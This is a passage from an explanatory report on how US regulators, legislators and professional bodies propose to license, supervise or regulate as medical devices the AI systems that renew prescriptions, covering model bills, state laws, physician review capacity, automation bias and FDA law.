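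In an editorial published alongside the proposal, Rittenberg and colleagues call it a "clever thought experiment" and agree that licensing is more flexible than device clearance. But they expect that a central regulator will still have to assess each model's potential for harm before release. They also consider it unsettled who takes responsibility for a treatment that an AI chose, and who pays for its errors. They write that medical boards know how to license people, but that it is not yet clear whether a similar body could gather enough expertise in AI.

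The proposal partly addresses the concern about central regulation, because the FDA could keep its premarket role. The doubt about expertise is harder to answer, since even FSMB's guidance does not cover autonomous use.

Supporters of licensing also disagree about the exams. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, told Medscape that AI needs its own tests because it can produce human-looking answers without thinking like a person. He describes a "fragile frontier", where a model does very well on one test and fails badly on another. Bressman now takes a similar view and writes that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark".

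Bergman relies much more on such exams. He published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel in April 2026. He told Penn LDI that an AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the USMLE and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department would certify these systems and charge developers fees, and its decisions would bind the states. Each licence would need renewal every year or two.

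Even Bergman, a leading advocate of licences for autonomous AI, describes a licence that does not allow autonomous prescribing. In Bergman's example, a rural clinic has lost most or all of its physicians, and a licensed AI might take histories and recommend next steps, "but not prescribe without a clinician".

Bergman also differs from Bressman and his co-authors on what to license. They would license the base model and leave local conditions to hospitals, whereas he would license a system for a defined scope in a particular setting. He argued that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer" when he criticised a White House plan to review powerful models before release. The same model could do well in a clinic with full patient records and badly on a website that has only pharmacy data, so Bergman's choice seems safer for prescribing.

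### The nurse practitioner precedent

Carmel Shachar, one of Bressman's co-authors, had worked on an earlier version of the idea in 2022, when she, Walker Morrell and Anthony Weiss compared autonomous AI with nurse practitioners. States regulate nurse practitioners in roughly three ways. Some let them diagnose, treat and prescribe without a physician. Others require a written agreement with a physician who works with them on near-equal terms. The strictest treat them as subordinates supervised by a physician.

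Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA assign each AI product to one of three matching levels. Their example is a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. At the supervisory level, a physician reviews every prescription before it takes effect. At the collaborative level, the physician might review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child. At the independent level, which they reserve for the lowest-risk products, no physician has to review anything.

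The physician and the product would work under a written protocol that states how the physician will review decisions and which functions are switched on. The physician would have to work at the practice that uses the product, specialise in the same field and be trained to oversee it. For example, a doctor could let the AI treat ordinary high blood pressure on its own but step in for patients who had recently had a heart attack. The FDA would set the minimum level of supervision according to the severity of the condition, and could relax it as evidence about the product improved.

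Utah's pilot has similar stages but doesn't use these names. Phase one matches the supervisory level, and the monthly sampling in phase three looks much like the collaborative level.

Under this framework, nobody licenses the AI, but if complaints arise, a regulator can cancel the protocol and bar the physician from overseeing such products. Morrell and colleagues think state medical boards may suit that role because the review would concern a doctor's conduct, which boards already review, rather than the software. This works only while a physician is involved. At the independent level, Morrell and colleagues expect that the developer and the institution could face liability instead.

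A systematic review by Yang and others found that giving nurse practitioners full independence increased access to care, especially for rural and underserved patients, without lowering its quality. Morrell and colleagues cite this review and predict similar benefits from AI, and possibly larger ones, because software can treat many patients at once.

That prediction is one of the framework's stated assumptions, and the research on nurses can't establish it. Nurse practitioners hold nursing qualifications and have clinical experience before any state lets them work alone. Unlike one nurse's bad habit, which affects only her own patients, a flaw in an AI agent can affect everyone who uses it. The comparison with nurses is more useful for matching supervision to risk than as evidence that AI will be safe without supervision.

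### A licence for the company

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, which published this second version on 17 August 2026. The bill would create a new kind of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", defined as "a corporate or legal entity". The company that operates the service would hold the licence, and a developer that never offers its model for patient care would not need one. If one company built an agent and another sold it to patients, Cicero's licence would bind the seller, while Bressman's would bind the builder.

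Every licence has a class and an autonomy level. Class A is for services that rely on the state's authority over medical practice instead of FDA clearance. Class B is for software that the FDA has cleared or approved, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. The levels work as follows:

- L0 is for tools that need no licence but whose operators want one, for instance to bill for them separately.
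- L1 is for advice on critical or urgent conditions that people rely on in place of a clinician's judgement.
- L2 is for AI that acts under a licensed clinician who can intervene.
- L3 is for AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a person supervising each case.

Services at L2 and L3 may order prescription drugs within their approved scope, but never controlled drugs, so only human prescribers could write oxycodone prescriptions like Dr Hale's. A service like Doctronic's would need a Class A licence unless it obtained FDA clearance. It would fall under L2 while a physician approved each renewal, and would probably need L3 once physicians checked only a sample.

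The first licence is normally provisional and lasts at least two years, though a company with strong safety results can apply for a full one sooner. During the provisional period, the state may confine the service to certain counties, cap the number of patients or require physicians to review cases. To get a full licence, the company must show that its service performs at least as well as human clinicians and have an approved plan for winding it down.

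In its explanatory page on the act, the institute argues that rural hospitals are struggling, that patients wait months for specialists, and that a state licence could put useful tools to work sooner than federal programmes can. Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI*, an earlier pitch to innovators, says that a licence would also turn clinical AI from a "cost center" into a service companies can bill for.

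### Deadlines and votes in the Cicero act

The act gives the state 30 days to check that an application is complete. If the state raises no problem in that time, the application counts as complete. The state then has 90 days to grant or deny the licence, or 120 if the company's plans for collecting data need a full ethics review.

If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence. One of its officials must first swear, under penalty of perjury, that the company meets the minimum requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. The licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first.

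Cicero wants the deadline to prevent officials from blocking an application by ignoring it. But if the office is overworked, the deadline could let an AI prescriber start before anyone has examined it. This is a realistic concern because Utah's AI office has a queue of pilot proposals.

The act also makes general restrictions hard to adopt. Two-thirds of a special board must approve any rule or benchmark that materially narrows what licensed AI services may do or makes it harder to enter the market. The state must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

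The August text gives this board nine members. Four are licensed clinicians, one represents the public, and four have expertise in a field such as health technology, AI, ethics or patient safety. A restriction therefore needs six votes, so the four experts could together block one that every other member supported.

Suppose several AI services had renewed blood pressure drugs for patients with failing kidneys. The official in charge could act alone to suspend one of those companies, but would need six votes to require every AI prescriber to check kidney function first, if that rule counted as a material restriction. Cicero says the six-vote requirement keeps professional "turf wars" out of safety decisions. It also slows the response to a danger that several companies share.

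The act forbids other boards to impose discipline, supervision requirements or conduct rules that restrict the lawful use of a licensed AI service. A medical board could still discipline a physician for independent misconduct, but not for relying on the AI as the act allows. Utah's medical board could still write its letter of protest under this act, but it would have even less power to follow it up.

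### From Iowa's bill to the August text

The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* follows an earlier form of the model, with the same deadlines, two-thirds vote and exclusion of other boards. Its board would be a regulator in its own right, while the August text calls the board "advisory" and gives most decisions to the director of the state's licensing division.

| Question | Iowa bill | August text |
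|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board? | 11 members, including a physician, a pharmacist, a nurse and a psychologist | Nine members, including four clinicians from any licensed profession |
| Who grants, suspends and revokes licences? | The board | The director, with the board's advice |
| Who writes the rules? | The board | The director |
| How many votes does a new restriction need? | Eight of 11 | Six of nine |

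The August board is called advisory and can only recommend that the director suspend a dangerous service, but it keeps the power to block new restrictions, including general safety rules. The governor can remove its members at will, and none of them has to be a physician or a pharmacist. The January version, Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), called the board the "Board of Autonomous Medical Practice", the same name that Iowa's bill uses.

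Cicero also narrowed a loophole. Both texts let a company serve certain patients despite limits on its licence, if the patient consents and a physician attests to the need. Eligible patients include those who live in areas short of doctors or have several chronic conditions. Iowa's wording lifts "any restrictions" the board has placed on the licence, which would include a requirement that physicians review the AI's decisions. The August text lifts only limits on geography, patient numbers and sites, so a requirement for physician review would still apply.

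Neither state's bill is known to have become law. Iowa House lawmakers advanced theirs in March 2026, and Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that a Cicero lobbyist was the only speaker in favour. Idaho's bill, H 945, reached the House on 25 March 2026 and went to the Business committee the same day. FastDemocracy's *H 945* shows no vote or later action.

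The text may reach more states through the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings legislators and companies together to write model bills. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* closely follows Cicero's August version. ALEC posted the act as a member's draft, which becomes official policy only if ALEC's task force and board approve it.

### A federal definition without a licence

Federal law lets pharmacies dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". H.R. 238, which its sponsor called the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would add some AI systems to that definition. The official title of U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) sets two conditions, and a system must meet both:

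- the state involved has authorised it to prescribe;
- the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it.

Under the bill, AI may prescribe a drug only if the state has authorised it, under a statute, to prescribe that drug, as LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* explains. A state could therefore allow AI to prescribe only blood pressure drugs. The bill also accepts several routes to meeting its FDA condition, including full approval, clearance based on similarity to an existing device, and emergency authorisation. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* lists these routes by section number.

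The bill removes one federal obstacle and leaves the rest to the states and the FDA. It creates no examination, disciplinary board or licence. It amends only the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so an AI system would still have no DEA registration and could not prescribe controlled drugs.

David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, where it remained in July 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. His similar bill of 2023 lapsed the same way. Bressman reads the bill as a sign that existing law may not allow AI to prescribe, since otherwise the law would not need to change.

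### One standard or fifty

The proposals differ most on who makes the decisions:

| Proposal | Who holds the licence | Who lets the AI practise | Who disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Developer, for the base model | Ideally a federal digital board | Digital boards or state medical boards |
| Morrell and colleagues | Nobody; a physician oversees the AI unless it is low-risk | FDA, which sets the level of oversight | Possibly state medical boards, acting on the physician |
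| Cicero Institute | Operating company | State licensing director | The same director |
| H.R. 238 | Nobody; the AI counts as a practitioner | State legislature and FDA together | Not covered |

Bressman's scheme would have kept Doctronic's refill service out of Utah until it had passed tests for the task and completed a supervised pilot in an accredited centre. The Cicero act would probably have admitted it much as Utah did, but with a provisional licence instead of a contract. H.R. 238 would not have helped it without FDA authorisation, because only companies with that authorisation could use the bill's new federal definition. If both became law, the Cicero act's Class A companies would be excluded from that definition too, since Class A is meant for services that do not rely on the FDA.

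Bressman favours licensing but calls Utah's approach "haphazard". He says companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and put the product into use with a promise to study it later. He compares this with American medicine in the late nineteenth century, when patients faced unevenly trained doctors and dubious remedies. In 1910 the Flexner Report exposed how widely medical schools varied, and reformers then standardised training. States still license doctors, but they all rely on much the same national requirements. Bressman wants equivalent national requirements for AI before any state licenses it.

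The Cicero act answers part of this criticism because the state would publish the benchmarks, so companies could not choose their own. But the act also defines what a service may do partly by the "intended use case" and performance data that the company submits. It also lets patients use the service while the state is still gathering evidence, which Bressman objects to.

Another problem is that the act would let a company with an unrestricted licence in one state obtain a licence in another without a second provisional period, unless the director found the first state's rules materially less protective. AI has no national examination like the one physicians share, so the standards of the first state to grant unrestricted licences could spread to the others.

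Bergman goes further than Bressman and advises states not to certify clinical competence at all. He would leave them in charge of scope of practice, supervision and enforcement, on top of a federal minimum. GRIP, a news service on regulation, reports that some developers are also lobbying federal officials for a single national licence because state-by-state approval slows them down. At least 47 states are considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI, according to an opinion article in STAT News (2026).

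Congress has created no such system, and Cicero's supporters can fairly say that waiting for one harms patients who cannot find a doctor. Bressman accepts that states want to move faster than Congress. He told Penn LDI that states should at least agree on common standards of their own instead of "letting model developers set the terms".

### Objections from clinicians

Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, opposed the Iowa bill, arguing that existing boards update their rules as medicine changes. He also wants a person with health care training to act as a safety check, especially while the models are new. Cicero's lobbyist replied that autonomous AI can provide care in places with too few clinicians.

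Nurses dispute that reply. In *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents teachers and health workers, Vicky Byrd of the Montana Nurses Association argues that AI would give hospitals "one more reason not to invest in safe staffing". Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, expects fewer doctors would choose primary care if AI took over routine visits. No state has a working licensing system for AI prescribers, so neither side has evidence from one.

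The union also fears that hospitals could use the act to attack staffing rules, because the August text says that oversight should not protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". But the text's binding clause applies to other licensing boards, so a staffing law that the legislature passed would probably survive, while a nursing board's rule that a nurse must supervise the AI might not.

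Massey predicts that companies would design these systems to earn as much as possible from every visit. To counter this, public insurers would pay by results or a fixed sum per patient under the act. They could pay for each service only where those methods would be impractical.

The Cicero Institute's broadest reply is that patients already use medical AI without oversight. On its page explaining the act, it says that consumer apps are "flooding the market" and that a licence would bring AI under insurance and regulation. The act does much less about those apps than this implies, because it exempts every tool that only gives information, as well as tools that advise patients on preventive care or non-critical chronic conditions. A chatbot that told a man to stop taking his blood pressure drug, lisinopril, could remain unlicensed, while a service that renewed the drug would need a licence.

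Under the act, the state could fine, suspend or close a licensed company, and patients could sue it under the ordinary standard of care. Massey therefore goes too far in saying that "it doesn't seem like there would be any accountability". Tibben's narrower objection is harder to answer, because at L3 no clinician has to look at a prescription before it takes effect. The act deals with this by requiring patients to acknowledge that the service "does not include routine human clinical oversight" and that they may go to a human clinician instead. That option is of little use to people in the areas without doctors that the act is meant to serve.

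## The case for keeping a licensed person answerable

At the Cicero act's highest autonomy level, a prescription can reach the pharmacy before any clinician has looked at it. Medical associations, most members of Utah's medical board and Public Citizen oppose this. They want AI to advise and a licensed person to decide, because only a person can owe a patient a professional duty, answer questions about a decision and lose their livelihood over it.

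Dr Hale's case illustrates the argument for keeping a licensed person answerable. Her board could ask her why she prescribed oxycodone to patients she never examined, and the DEA could judge whether she accepted responsibility. An AI agent that renewed the same prescriptions could produce an explanation on request, but it would have no career to lose. In a letter to Utah's AI office in May 2026, Public Citizen wrote that "no AI system assumes professional ethical duties." It also complained that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

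Under the Cicero act, a company can still be held to account, but none of its officers would have considered the individual patient. Defenders of the clinician's role want whoever answers for a prescription to have decided on it.

### What the professional bodies ask for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest association of physicians, has the most detailed position. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints its standing policy. Under this policy, clinical decisions that AI influences must include set points at which a "qualified human" can step in, and with few exceptions that human should be able to override the AI. The greater the possible harm, the earlier a physician should apply his or her own judgement. The AMA's definition of a qualified human, a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, excludes nurse practitioners.

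Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, attached that policy to a resolution she submitted in March 2026. She asked AMA to draft model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe, and against any FSMB move to enable independent licences for AI "providers". AMA says its delegates adopted policies in June that treat AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Much of the detail in those policies concerns insurers that use AI to refuse coverage.

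The AMA's later statements address AI agents more directly. In October it published a framework under which agentic AI may be given clinical authority only when evidence supports it (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). In November, in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, it ruled out licensing AI as a physician. These positions are compatible if AI takes on more tasks while a physician keeps the licence and makes the final decisions.

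The FSMB's 2024 guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, makes physicians responsible for using AI and accountable for harm that follows. Physicians who act on an AI's suggestion should be ready to explain why. The AMA agrees that a physician should decide, but it would shift more of the blame to others when the tool fails. Under its policy, physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about it, and developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for failures.

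Public Citizen wants a clinician to review each patient's circumstances before a prescription is started, renewed or changed. Steinbrook (2026), a physician who directs the group's health research, adds in *Outrage of the Month* that state medical boards rather than commerce departments should decide how AI enters clinical practice. Steinbrook also objects to the term "AI doctor", which Doctronic uses in its marketing.

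### Laws that keep the decision with a clinician

Texas has written part of this view into law. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or a course of treatment if no other law prohibits that use. According to the AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), practitioners must also tell patients about the AI, stay within the scope of their licence, and review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards.

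The practitioner, not the company that built the tool, carries these duties. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, from $5,000 per violation up to $250,000 for knowingly using health information for financial gain, and licensing agencies can discipline offenders. A service whose physicians checked only a sample of renewals, as in the third phase of Doctronic's contract, would struggle to meet a requirement to review every record.

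California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers and deployers from using words in a product or its advertising that imply the AI holds a health care licence or that a licensed person is providing the advice. The relevant professional board enforces the law and can seek a court order. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The law does not stop AI from giving medical advice, so a company could comply by changing its marketing and how its chatbot introduces itself, without changing the chatbot's clinical decisions.

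Oregon has a similar but narrower rule that bars any "nonhuman entity" from using nursing titles such as nurse practitioner, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a briefing by the law firm Quarles. The firm also asks whether the word "practitioner" in other states' laws already excludes AI, and whether a pharmacy in one of those states could safely fill a renewal that an AI issued in Utah. Most states have not answered either question. Twelve states have also passed laws on "companion" chatbots, which hold continuing, human-like conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, list false claims about licensed services among the problems these laws commonly address.

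The strictest laws concern therapy. Illinois forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also forbids therapists to let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients therapeutically, though they may use it for notes and administration. Rhode Island closely copied the Illinois law in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version that month, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on the website of the app Veisund. Nevada forbids companies to present AI as a therapist or doctor, or to program it specifically for work that would count as professional mental health care if a person did it.

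Counts of these bans differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. But according to Moen, Tennessee's law only forbids advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional, which is closer to California's rule than to a ban on practice.

The laws punish different people:

| Law | Who can be punished | Who enforces it | Penalty |
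|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners and health care organisations | Attorney general; licensing agencies | Civil penalties from $5,000 per violation; licence discipline |
| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI | Health licensing boards | Court orders; each forbidden term counts separately |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Anyone who offers AI therapy without a licensed professional; therapists who delegate too much | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $10,000 per violation |
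| Nevada AB 406 | Companies that offer AI as a therapist | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Anyone who advertises AI as a mental health professional | The state, under its consumer protection act; injured people can also sue | $5,000 per violation |

No penalty under any of these laws appears to be public yet, so it is unclear how strictly the agencies will apply them or how much the therapy bans restrict prescribing. The Illinois law covers therapy and, the AMA notes, does not apply to physicians, so it may not cover an AI that only renews antidepressants. Nevada's wording is broader and might cover a service like Legion Health's.

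State lawmakers have proposed human involvement in AI mental health services much more often than oversight by the boards that license and discipline professionals. In *Governing AI in Mental Health*, Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues (2025) searched bills introduced in all 50 states between January 2022 and May 2025. They found 143 that could affect AI in mental health, 20 of which had become law. Forty-nine of the bills required a human to monitor, approve or take part in the service. Only 17 gave professional licensing boards any oversight, 12 tied violations directly to professional discipline, and two dealt with prescribing.

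### How many cases one clinician can review

A rule that a clinician must decide works only if the clinician has enough time to review each case. Suppose a company's AI agent processes 10,000 prescription renewals a day, and a physician must approve each one before it goes to a pharmacy. At 60 seconds each, the reviews take about 167 hours. If each physician reviews for eight hours without a break, the company needs 21 physicians every day.

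| Time per renewal | Hours of review a day | Physicians needed | Cases per physician in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 42 | 6 | 1,920 |
| 60 seconds | 167 | 21 | 480 |
| 5 minutes | 833 | 105 | 96 |

A physician can compare the drug and dose with the pharmacy record and read the patient's answers in 60 seconds, but she can't also phone the patient about a new cough or look for a missing kidney test. Utah's board wanted someone to check for side effects and interactions at every refill, which would often take closer to five minutes. Each extra minute per review adds 167 hours of physicians' time a day, so the company has a strong reason to keep reviews short.

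Checking a sample after the renewals have gone out takes much less time. A 5% sample of 10,000 renewals is 500 cases, or just over eight hours at a minute each. Suppose ten of each day's renewals are dangerous and the reviewers recognise every dangerous case they see. They would find one every two days on average, and the patient might already have taken the drug. Sampling can reveal a recurring fault, but it protects few of the patients the fault affects first.

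### Why reviewers miss errors

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a wrong answer because a machine supplied it, a tendency called *automation bias*. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for it in a randomised trial in Pakistan, published in NEJM AI in 2026. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations.

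The researchers gave 22 physicians correct recommendations for all six cases and gave the other 22 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. According to the preprint, average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7).

These physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than the reviewers in the invented company, and had been warned about AI errors in training. Even so, they did not reliably correct the AI's mistakes. The trial was small, however, and tested diagnosis on paper rather than refills for real patients. It had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing correct advice on three cases rather than from being misled by the errors. Because every participant had received the training, the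 trial also cannot show whether it helped.

Some physicians conclude that the human reviewer should be removed. In a JAMA opinion article in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argued that AI rivals or outperforms doctors at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical work by 2030. They also warn that reliance on AI erodes doctors' skills, which would make the reviewers worse over time. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that practising medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test.

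Emanuel's argument challenges the safety case for human review more than the case for keeping a person answerable. A state could accept that an AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors and still want a named person to answer for the mistakes it does make. But if that person no longer improves the decisions, she is mainly there to take the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car is built to crumple in a crash and absorb the force that would otherwise hurt the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way. People blame the operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent, and the technology and its makers keep their reputation.

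One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its cooling water. The panel's design had led them towards this mistake, but much of the blame still fell on them. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Pilots who had spent most of their flying time monitoring automation suddenly had to fly by hand.

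An AI prescribing service could put a physician in the same position. Suppose Dr Hale takes a job at the invented company and approves 480 renewals a day. One is for a man on lisinopril whose kidneys have started to fail. His laboratory result is in a hospital record that the system never queried, so her screen shows a stable patient and a green recommendation to approve. She approves the renewal, and he is badly hurt. The medical board can examine her decision and restrict her licence. It has no such power over the managers who set the pace or the engineers who chose what her screen shows.

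The board could fairly ask why the physician took a job that left her a minute per patient. But punishing her would not connect the hospital's records to the system, and the company could replace her the next day. Utah has promised not to discipline physicians who only lend their names to Doctronic's renewals. This protects them from unfair blame, but it also removes the threat to their livelihoods, which is the basis of the case for keeping a licensed person answerable.

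### Limits, refusals and audits

Supporters of human review can answer that these faults come from bad review, and that states could set conditions for good review. Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), three pharmacists at a hospital in Costa Rica, take this position in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*. They point out that "human-in-the-loop" can mean anything from dismissing an alert to independently assessing the patient. They ask that reviewers have enough time, the relevant information, suitable training, and an employer that backs them when they override the AI.

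They would also give reviewers authority over the whole system. A pharmacist who answers for an AI's decisions should see its performance data and incident reports, and should be able to restrict or halt a function that looks unsafe. Dr Hale could then stop all lisinopril renewals until the company connected the hospital records, rather than only rejecting the cases in which she happened to notice a problem.

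A cap on caseload would deal with the shortage of time. States already limit how many people a physician may supervise in some arrangements. Texas, for example, generally allows a physician to delegate prescribing to no more than seven full-time nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A similar rule for AI would limit cases rather than agents, because one agent can produce as many prescriptions as thousands of assistants. Texas's SB 1188 requires practitioners to review AI records but sets no daily limit on the number of records and no minimum time for each.

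Under the cap of 96 cases per physician, the invented company would need its 105 physicians, and rural areas that lack doctors would gain less from the AI. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues would scale the review to the risk. They would require both a pharmacist and a prescriber to approve high-risk decisions, such as those on blood thinners, insulin or opioids, and would let AI do preparatory work, such as summarising a patient's medicines, under lighter controls. They present this as a proposal not yet tested in practice. Because they oppose all autonomous prescribing, their scheme would reduce the reviewers' workload but not eliminate it.

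Someone must also check the reviewers. Public Citizen wants companies to record when clinicians intervene, override or reject the AI's output, and to keep the information the system used and its recommendations. An auditor could then find a physician who approved 480 renewals in a day and rejected none. That would not prove carelessness, because the AI might have been right every time. A stronger test would be to add invented cases with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewer stopped before any prescription went out. If Dr Hale missed most of the errors when she spent one minute on each case but caught them when she spent five, the regulator would have grounds to slow the company's queue before considering action against her licence.

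## The case for regulating AI prescribers as medical devices

Audits of reviewers start only once an AI agent is already handling patients' prescriptions. Supporters of device regulation want the agent tested earlier. They see an AI prescriber as a product, like a pacemaker or an insulin pump, so they think the FDA should judge its safety before a company sells it and its maker should answer for any defects. Groups representing doctors and hospitals are lobbying for something similar. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these products, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

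### Products and practice

The federal government regulates medical products, while the states regulate medical practice. For example, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a new surgical robot, and a state board decides who may operate with it. Congress wrote this division into the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which leaves practitioners free to use any legally marketed device on their own patients.

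An AI prescriber resembles both a medical device and a clinician. A company builds, sells and updates it, but it also decides whether a patient gets another 90 days of lisinopril, which used to be a clinician's job. Doctronic relies on the second point. Aguilar (2026) reports in *When is an AI doctor a medical device?* that the company said its system was engaged in "the practice of medicine" and so exempt from the FDA's authority. Bressman reports that Utah takes the same view, because the power to prescribe comes from licensing law, which belongs to the states. The Cicero act's Class A licence is also based on this theory.

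The theory is a reasonable account of who may prescribe, but a weaker reason to exempt the software from device regulation, since a state's power over surgeons has never exempted their instruments. The FDA makes only a narrow exception for practitioners. According to Health Law Advisor, a blog by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, licensed practitioners need not register as manufacturers if they make or alter a device solely for use in their own practice. Dr Hale could write an app that tracks her patients' blood pressure and share it with colleagues in her practice, but she would become a manufacturer if she promoted it to doctors outside it.

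A company that offers an agent to the public falls well outside that exception. The firm adds that state medical boards are not set up to review software. The FDA has filled similar gaps before. When hospitals began to clean and reuse single-use devices to save money, the agency treated the hospitals as manufacturers, and Congress endorsed its position in 2002. Doctronic's argument is also risky for any company that copies it elsewhere, because many states' bans on the corporate practice of medicine forbid what Doctronic says it is doing.

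### Whether a refill agent is a device

The law professors Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the oncologist Ravi Parikh concluded in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2026 that Doctronic's system "should probably be considered a device", according to excerpts in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. The definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers any machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Because the definition depends on intended use rather than technology, a company's own description of its product matters. Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, quote a description of Doctronic's system as conducting a "comprehensive medical assessment" that mirrors a physician's decision-making, which sounds like a medical purpose.

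Since 2016 the Act has excluded some *clinical decision support* software, which gives recommendations to health care professionals. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. A program that warns Dr Hale about a drug interaction and shows her the evidence could qualify. Doctronic's agent could not in phase two, because no professional sees its recommendation before it reaches the pharmacy. Phase one is less clear. A doctor reviews each renewal, but the agent has interviewed the patient and gathered the facts she sees, and a doctor in a hurry may well rely primarily on it.

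The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion on 6 January 2026. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) reports that the update relaxed key device requirements. But under the guidance, it still matters whether software supports or replaces a professional's judgement and whether the professional can review its reasoning, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The change therefore helps tools that advise doctors but does little for an agent that acts without one. Bressman also concludes that autonomous refills meet the definition of a device under the FDA's guidance documents.

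If AI prescribers count as medical devices, a company would typically need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration before launching one, even for a pilot, Gerke says in the University of Illinois' *Paper: Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*.

### The misbranding argument

Gerke and her co-authors make a second argument that would hold even if the software were not a device. Under the provision that H.R. 238 would amend, a pharmacy *misbrands* a prescription drug if it dispenses the drug without a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law". A refill also needs the prescriber's authorisation. Misbranding can bring civil or criminal penalties. Because the violation is the dispensing, these penalties could fall on the pharmacy that filled the renewal, which may know nothing about how the AI reached its decision.

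Gerke reads that phrase as meaning a licensed human being. Steinbrook writes that the drugs would have counted as misbranded without Utah's waiver, which implies that the waiver solves the problem. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen disagree. Federal law overrides, or *pre-empts*, a state law that conflicts with it. Utah therefore cannot waive a federal requirement, and it does not try to in its contract with Doctronic.

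Utah's defenders could argue that "licensed by law" means licensed by state law, because states license practitioners, and that a state could therefore choose to license software. But Utah has not done that, and its AI office says that the sandbox agreements license nobody, which makes this defence hard to use. A state that passed the Cicero act would be better placed to try it, and H.R. 238 would settle the point for systems that meet its conditions.

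The remaining consideration is the physician's name on the prescription, which answers most of the objection in phase one. A licensed doctor approves each renewal before it goes out, although Fierce Healthcare quotes Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, as saying that "the AI is still doing all the work". Legally, the doctor is in much the same position as one who signs refills that a nurse has prepared.

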